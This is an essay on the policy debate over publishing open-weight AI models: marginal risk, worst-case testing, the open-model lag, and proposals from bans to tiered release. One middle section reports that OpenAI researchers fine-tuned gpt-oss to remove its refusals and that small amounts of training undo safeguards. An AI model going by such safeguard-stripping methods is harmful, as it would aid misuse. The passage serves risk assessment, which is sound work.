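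Describing the threat is harder for an attack that has never happened. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has occurred and work out which decisions led to it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, does this for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. It examines mistakes by developers, distributors and governments, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong. All three groups matter because the risk from a release also depends on what hosting sites and governments do. But a plausible route to an attack doesn't show how likely the attack is, and nobody can check predictions about the first attack until it happens.

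### When many small risks add up

A limit on the marginal risk of each release doesn't cap the total risk, which can still rise in small steps. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers choose the size of each step. A company can meet any such limit by releasing smaller improvements more often, and ten companies that each add 1% a month together add 10% a month.

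Estimates of marginal risk can also miss most of the danger when models are substitutes for one another. Suppose three public models are equally useful to a terrorist and together create a 1% risk of an attack. Removing any one of them wouldn't lower that risk, because the terrorist would use another. Each developer could therefore truthfully claim that its model's marginal risk is zero.

A comment on the LessWrong post gives a more extreme example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so. The probability of disaster is then 89.3%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds less than three percentage points to a risk that is already unacceptable.

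Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, allowed for comparisons with competitors' models. The justification is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if a rival offers an equally capable model without them. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely be sure how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model makes them worse. And if one company drops its safeguards, all the others may have an excuse to do the same at once.

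One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts comparing a new model with the best models already available and comparing it with the world before modern AI, for example with the technology of 2023. A fixed baseline shows the accumulated risk, but it can be unfair to developers who release later. If earlier models already account for almost all of the acceptable risk, a regulator might forbid a new model that adds very little, while the models responsible for most of the risk remain public. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still says that a developer must not justify each open release by comparing it with the last, which it calls "a slippery slope".

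The best defence of judging each release by its marginal risk is that society can adapt. The first *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defences could keep the added risk low even as models become more capable. Suppose each release adds 0.05 percentage points of risk, and defenders remove 5% of the accumulated risk before the next release. The total then levels off at about one percentage point instead of growing without limit. If releases come twice as often, defenders remove only 2.5% between releases, and the total levels off at about two percentage points. The report also says that companies or regulators need a stable limit on total risk before they can judge whether an addition is acceptable.

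A company deciding whether to publish its model's weights should use marginal risk, because it controls only its own model. Its estimate should include the effect of its release on other companies. If publication adds 0.05 percentage points of risk directly and persuades four rivals to publish models that each add as much, its marginal risk is 0.25 points. A regulator who sets rules for every company should look at the total risk.

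### How OpenAI tested its own open model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They removed its tendency to refuse dangerous requests and trained it further in biology and hacking, to simulate an attacker who had skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but could not build such a model from scratch. Developers of open models had usually tested how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can modify.

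The modified gpt-oss refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. It did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the modified model was about as good as o3 and three to five points better than an open model from DeepSeek. It was weaker than o3 at hacking and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights might add a little biological risk, and their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish them.

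Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added, because they didn't give rival open models the same extra training. But they had limited training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did. They also measured added risk only by test scores, which don't account for existing defences or how easy it is to build new ones.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI compared its model with a "moving target" and made the decision without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could gradually push abilities to a dangerous level, so developers should consider absolute risk too. Their method is still useful, but their reassuring result was about a 2025 model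 and is very weak evidence about the much stronger open models of 2026.

### Safeguards that resist removal

Most safeguards can't survive hostile modification, which accounts for much of the risk that publishing a model's weights adds. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can often undo a model's refusals, and that methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge tend to hide it instead. Removing safeguards also increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

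The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this can be ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences that developers add afterwards. Tse and colleagues say that it did not reduce unrelated abilities in recent studies, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that it may affect beneficial ones. For example, a vaccine researcher might need some of the missing knowledge.

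The gpt-oss study is a reason not to rely on weak filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biological training data, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a comparable model trained on the full data. Even a well-filtered model can use dangerous information that somebody supplies later, for instance through a search tool. Filtering is probably also less effective against hacking, because finding a software flaw takes much the same knowledge as repairing it.

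Other researchers are trying to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer could withhold, or to make a model run only with an authorised key. Nobody has yet demonstrated either method on a leading model. A company should therefore assume that attackers can remove most of its safeguards, and should count a more durable safeguard as reducing the risk only after trying to defeat it.

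### How long defenders have

The most capable models have usually been closed, so defenders have some time to prepare before an open model catches up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates this lag for hacking at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The estimate is based on GLM-5.2, the best open model, which Z.AI released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

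The figure for the network attack is less certain because it comes from fewer tests. The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them. The estimate covers only hacking, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar lag of four to eight months for AI in general.

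During the lag, defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws in their software and repair them before criminals can run the same search with a model that has no safeguards. If organisations make these repairs at a constant rate and take six months on average, 81% of them are ready after ten months, 69% after seven, and only 49% after four. Organisations without access to the best models depend on others to find the flaws for them.

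A jump by a closed model doesn't necessarily shorten this period. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model of similar strength would have appeared between August and November. The Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws but far behind the leading American models. Defenders may therefore have more time after such a jump, but they also have many more flaws to repair.

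A jump by an open model is more dangerous than one by a closed model because defenders might have no time to prepare. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.5 months, a model that is four to seven months behind can handle tasks between a half and a quarter as long. An open developer could close that gap with a single two- to fourfold improvement, which is much smaller than what AI Impacts would count as a jump. The gap would also close if a leading company published its best model.

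### Testing the benefits

Claims about the benefits of open models need the same scrutiny as claims about their risks. The best-measured benefit is lower cost. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and some of the difference may come from cheaper design or lower profits rather than open weights. The tasks also involved hacking, so criminals can get the same savings.

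Evidence about the wider economy is mostly indirect. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's output, and that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% to national output worldwide. Neither figure measures open AI models, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that studies of these models' economic effects are scarce. Publishing weights also reveals less than publishing source code, because outsiders usually can't see the training data or reproduce the model.

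Research is a more direct benefit. Some safety research requires the weights, including part of AISI's own work, and researchers can keep using a downloaded model after a company would have retired a closed one. But weights alone aren't enough to trace a model's biases to its training data. A company could preserve much of this benefit by giving only approved researchers access to the weights. This would exclude researchers the company doesn't know or doesn't like, who may be the most likely to find faults it would prefer to hide.

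Privacy is a real advantage for organisations that are not allowed to send their data elsewhere, although many of them could use an older or smaller model. The effect on the concentration of power is harder to judge. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models cost Meta around $6 million in computing, an expense that users of the published weights avoided. Users can also decide how a model should behave. But they still depend on a few makers of advanced chips, and on a few companies for the strongest open models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says that most of these models are Chinese. The first *International AI Safety Report* found it unclear whether open releases increase or reduce competition overall.

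If a similar open model already exists, publishing a new one adds less benefit as well as less risk. Suppose the company's model would, without any existing alternative, bring a gain of 10 units and a 1% chance of losing 500 units in a catastrophe, for an expected value of about +4.9. If an existing model already provides nine tenths of the gain and creates nine tenths of the risk, publishing adds 1 unit and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, for an expected value of about +0.5. The company should still publish. But if the existing model provides nine tenths of the gain and creates only half of the risk, because the new model is much better at dangerous tasks, the expected value is about −1.5 and the company should withhold the weights.

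## Deciding whether to publish, and the policies on offer

Suppose a model similar to the company's is already public, which cuts both the risk and the benefit of publishing the new one to a fifth. Publishing then adds a 0.2% chance of the 500-unit catastrophe and a benefit of 2 units, so its expected value falls from +4.9 to about +1.0.

A developer who adjusts only one of the two numbers gets a badly wrong answer. With the risk at 0.2% and the benefit still at 10, publishing seems to be worth +8.98, about nine times its true value. With the benefit at 2 and the risk still at 1%, it seems to be worth −3.02. A company that wants to publish will be tempted to adjust only the risk. It will readily point out that criminals could already use another model, but is less likely to mention that its customers could too.

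The next table shows how the best choice changes with the assumptions. As before, a delay reduces the benefit by a fifth and halves the probability of catastrophe, and withholding is worth 0. The benefit is 10 units unless the table gives another figure. A risk-averse company uses Buchak's formula with r(p) = p².

| Assumptions | Publish now | Publish after a delay | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
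| One in a hundred, loss of 500 | +4.9 | +5.46 | Delay |
| One in a thousand, loss of 500 | +9.49 | +7.75 | Publish now |
| One in a hundred, loss of 25,000 | −240.1 | −117.0 | Withhold |
| One in a thousand, loss of 25,000 | −15.01 | −4.50 | Withhold |
| One in a hundred, loss of 500, risk-averse company | −0.15 | +2.93 | Delay |
| One in a thousand, loss of 500, risk-averse company | +8.98 | +7.49 | Publish now |
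| Similar model already public: 0.2%, benefit of 2, loss of 500 | +1.00 | +1.10 | Delay |
| Less dangerous model already public: 0.5%, benefit of 2, loss of 500 | −0.51 | +0.35 | Delay |

The size of the loss matters most. If the loss is 25,000 units, the company should withhold the model at either probability. It should publish at once only if the probability is below about one in 6,250, and after a delay only if it is below about one in 1,560. Risk aversion matters less, since with a loss of 500 units, a risk-averse company that can delay makes the same choice as any other.

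Delay is the best choice in half of the rows. When a similar model is already public, delay is better by only a tenth of a unit, and in that case a company with no plan for using the time should publish now. In the last row, where the public model is less dangerous than the company's, publishing immediately does more harm than good.

### The dispute of July 2026

Governments have to decide for many models at once, and they know less about each one than its developer does. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. According to The Next Web, the licence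 requirement was the first export control on specific AI models instead of chips. It worked quickly, though crudely, because Anthropic still controlled the only official copies.

A few weeks later Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the Chinese model as approaching the performance of the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, although it was far behind them at exploiting software flaws. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies it accused of stealing American research through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare.

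Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, answered on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open models let businesses and universities build on advanced AI without training it themselves, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose a ban because, they say, defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. By 27 July the letter had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land, and the number later passed 230.

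Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and companies such as Microsoft benefit when the models they build into their products are cheap. Closed developers would gain from rules that restrict free competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep smaller ones out. Axios had grouped OpenAI with Anthropic two days before the letter appeared, but OpenAI later signed the letter.

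Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who rarely operate as legitimate American businesses, or a foreign army using a secret model. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

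Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. That is a good reason not to apply conclusions about software to biology. He says tests should settle such questions, but testing a model can measure only how much it helps an attacker. Estimating how fast defenders can respond requires other evidence.

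The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic's argument about China concerns which state should have powerful AI, so it is about American policy and not safety. The objection is fair on chips and distillation, but it doesn't apply to the proposal to test every capable model. The statement leaves open the harder question of what should happen to a model that fails. If the government may block that model, mandatory testing amounts to a ban on publishing it. The question is urgent because, as Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten, the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

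Alexander himself is neutral. He values open models as the only AI that users can really own, and compares the alternative to serfdom under a few corporations. He doubts that open models can remain legal in the long run, but he would rather wait until a first small disaster settles the matter than use political influence to seek a ban now. He worries less about a takeover by an open model, because he expects closed models to stay about six months ahead. If the closed models are safe, they can help people prepare, but he adds that nobody yet knows how to make them safe.

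By mid-October the administration had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, as Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. The American response was mainly procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for domestic open models.

### Open by default

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes the most developed case for letting companies publish. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that no cheaper measure can reduce. The developer's safeguards are only one defence among many, since banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair software, and sellers of synthetic DNA can check their customers. If every open model has to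 be less capable than the best closed ones, schools, hospitals and small businesses will have to rent essential technology from a handful of companies. Developers had already shared over 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which suggests how much experimentation a restriction could prevent.

The essay's test for a restriction depends on confidence as well as probability and severity, so a poorly supported estimate counts for less. Expected value instead uses the average of the plausible probabilities, however far apart they are. Doubt about an estimate is a reason to delay an irreversible release while looking for better evidence, not a reason to treat the risk as smaller.

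The policy also assumes that evidence of danger will arrive before the dangerous model does. The essay compares AI with groceries and electricity, but a government can take a bad batch of food off the shelves and can't do the same with a published model. The essay says that even the best models give criminals only negligible advantages, which was easier to believe in August 2025 than after Claude Mythos Preview. It does allow governments, if necessary, to require outside tests before a release and a written decision that takes account of the risks. This is close to Amodei's mandatory testing, and the two proposals differ mainly over what a government should do when the results are unclear.

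An article in Tech Policy Press calls bans on open models a terrible idea but argues that these models should still be subject to rules on reducing risk. Their everyday use creates likely and foreseeable harms, just as the use of closed models does, and the article argues that developers of open models should also have to reduce those harms to an acceptable level.

There is also an economic argument against open models. Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, calls them "inherently decelerationist" because companies will invest less in advanced AI if others give away something similar. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mixture of open and closed models. Even if Ball is right, slower progress would benefit anyone who fears a capability jump.

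### Tiers and staged release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose replacing the choice between open and closed release with tiers of openness, in which a developer earns wider release by demonstrating safety. For example, a company might publish the weights of a model that passed every test, give only approved researchers the weights of one whose safety was in doubt, and offer a dangerous one only through a monitored service. They also want new standards and a better prepared society, so that more models could qualify for the open tier.

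This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas AI Frontiers puts it on the government. Tiers suit cases in which wrongly publishing would be much worse than wrongly withholding. They work only if developers can meet the standard of proof. No practical number of passed tests could rule out a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, so if a regulator demanded such proof, nothing would qualify for the open tier.

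The boundary between tiers must also be either fixed or moving. If it is a fixed level of ability, nearly every useful model will eventually cross it. If it moves with the best closed models, open models can keep improving, but they may become dangerous while still trailing the closed ones. A moving boundary makes sense only if defenders improve as fast as the boundary moves.

Staged release applies the same idea over time. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz passes on researcher Neil Chowdhury's suggestion that outside researchers could study a model's internals without the developer publishing its weights. He warns against repeating Meta's experience with the first Llama model, whose weights leaked after the company sent download links to approved researchers. Researchers would therefore have to work on the developer's computers, and the developer would choose who gets access.

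A delay harms users more when progress is fast, because the model they are waiting for will be further behind the newest ones when they get it. Fast progress also gives defenders with early access a larger lead over attackers who have to wait. Whether staged release is worthwhile therefore depends on who gets early access and what they fix before the wider release.

### Export controls

Export controls are poorly suited to model weights that anyone can download. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and the weights of some closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were already public, and so did not affect most open development. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

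If a government applied export controls to open models, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy. An article in Just Security argues that this would destroy open access while doing little about foreign risks or misuse at home. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints".

Computing power is one such point, because a developer needs it before there are any weights to publish. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule covers remote access, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting chips abroad.

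The argument for chip controls is that they affect developers whom American law can't otherwise reach. It assumes that computing power limits what those developers can build. Distillation weakens that limit because it produces a good model with much less computing, and smuggling weakens it too. Chip controls also slow down a harmless medical model as much as a dangerous one, and they do nothing about weights that are already public.

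### Bans

The best argument for a ban starts from the fact that nobody can take back published weights. Mowshowitz argues that a law can't both prevent catastrophes and let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government learns about it. He also argues that a ban could protect freedom as well as safety. If a truly dangerous model became public, the government might end up watching what people do on their own computers, which would restrict their freedom more than withholding the model would.

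The Next Web makes the standard objection that restricting one kind of model only takes the ability away from people who follow the rules. It notes that Anthropic argued much the same in June, when it protested that other companies' models had the ability that worried the Commerce Department. The objection is strong only when an equally capable model is public, because most criminals can't train a leading model themselves.

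In the United States, a ban might also violate the constitutional right to free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

In the table, a ban on publishing a class of models is justified only if the loss is closer to 25,000 units than to 500, or the probability is above about 3%. The ban must also take effect before somebody publishes such a model. A ban on *using* foreign models depends on different assumptions. It might protect government data from a model with hidden flaws, which would justify a procurement rule, but it does little to stop a terrorist from running a foreign model on a laptop.

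### The law at the end of 2026

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open models for risks but not restrict them yet. Federal law still contains no general ban on publishing weights. The administration's review of new frontier models is voluntary, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that it exempts American companies' open models. The exemption is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because a developer can't withdraw an open model after finding a problem.

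The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would neither ban open models nor exempt them. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. The auditors would judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the "probability and magnitude" of each. This is close to an expected-value test, and the bill uses the same thresholds for a catastrophe as California's law. But the auditors would compare all of a model's benefits with only its catastrophic risks. The benefit of 10 units in the running example was calculated after subtracting fraud and other ordinary harms. The bill's test would not subtract them, so a model would pass more easily than it should.

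Mowshowitz also criticises the bill for not requiring developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. A company could therefore justify an enormous risk by promising enormous benefits. The audit applies only to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a smaller company could publish an equally dangerous model without an audit.

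Under the bill, publishing the weights of a model that a company already offers as a service could count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new public report on the model. The bill is less clear about marginal risk. It disregards information only if people can find it in sources other than AI models, which suggests that a company couldn't justify a release by arguing that a rival's model already provides the same information. Yet it counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and it doesn't say whether help from an existing open model is publicly available.

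In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model for 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. An order would cover modified versions, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly acting with them. Anyone who had downloaded the weights independently could keep using them, so for an open model the power is useful mainly before publication. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill that would require companies to be able to shut down the models they host, excludes open models.

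The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September. The bill would override state laws on the same subjects, including California's, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By contrast, a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans.

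The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall could remove an open model from official download pages and commercial products, but not from private computers.

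China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, mainly govern services offered to the public in China. They apply more directly to a company that runs a public chatbot than to one that only publishes model weights for others to run.

### When other countries publish anyway

A restriction in one country may only postpone a danger. Suppose an American company's open model would bring 10 units of benefit and a one-in-forty chance of the 500-unit catastrophe, both spread evenly over five years. Publishing it has an expected value of −2.75, so the government forbids it. Six months later a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model. The world loses a tenth of the benefit and avoids a tenth of the risk, which gives

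0.9775 × 9 − 0.0225 × 500 ≈ −2.45

The ban alone improves the expected value by only 0.3 units. But if defenders use the six months it lasts in practice to reduce the remaining risk by a third, the probability drops to 1.5% and the expected value rises to about +1.4, which makes the ban worth roughly 4 units. Most of that value comes from the defenders' work, so a government that restricts a release without paying for software repairs or vaccine research gains very little.

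The restriction also affects whose models people use. A second article in Just Security argues that ending open development in the United States probably wouldn't slow China, and would lead governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere to build on Chinese models. This shift is a serious drawback if American developers test their models more carefully. It matters less for the immediate risk of misuse, since most of the strongest open models are already Chinese.

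Amodei accepts that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons may be possible because a pandemic would threaten China too. This reasoning is weaker for hacking, because a state might hope to keep the advantage for itself.

Forecasters expect governments to restrict AI releases eventually, with or without an agreement. The median expert and the median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The question covers closed models as well as open ones, so the chance of a restriction on open weights is probably lower. The June order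 against Anthropic didn't count, because both models were already available.

Some panellists thought a restriction would come late because companies hold back dangerous models voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That is less reassuring for open models, since one developer that doesn't hold back is enough to make a dangerous model public. The prospect of a ban may even speed up publication, because a developer who expects to lose the right to publish next year has a reason to publish now, and a later law can't reverse the release.
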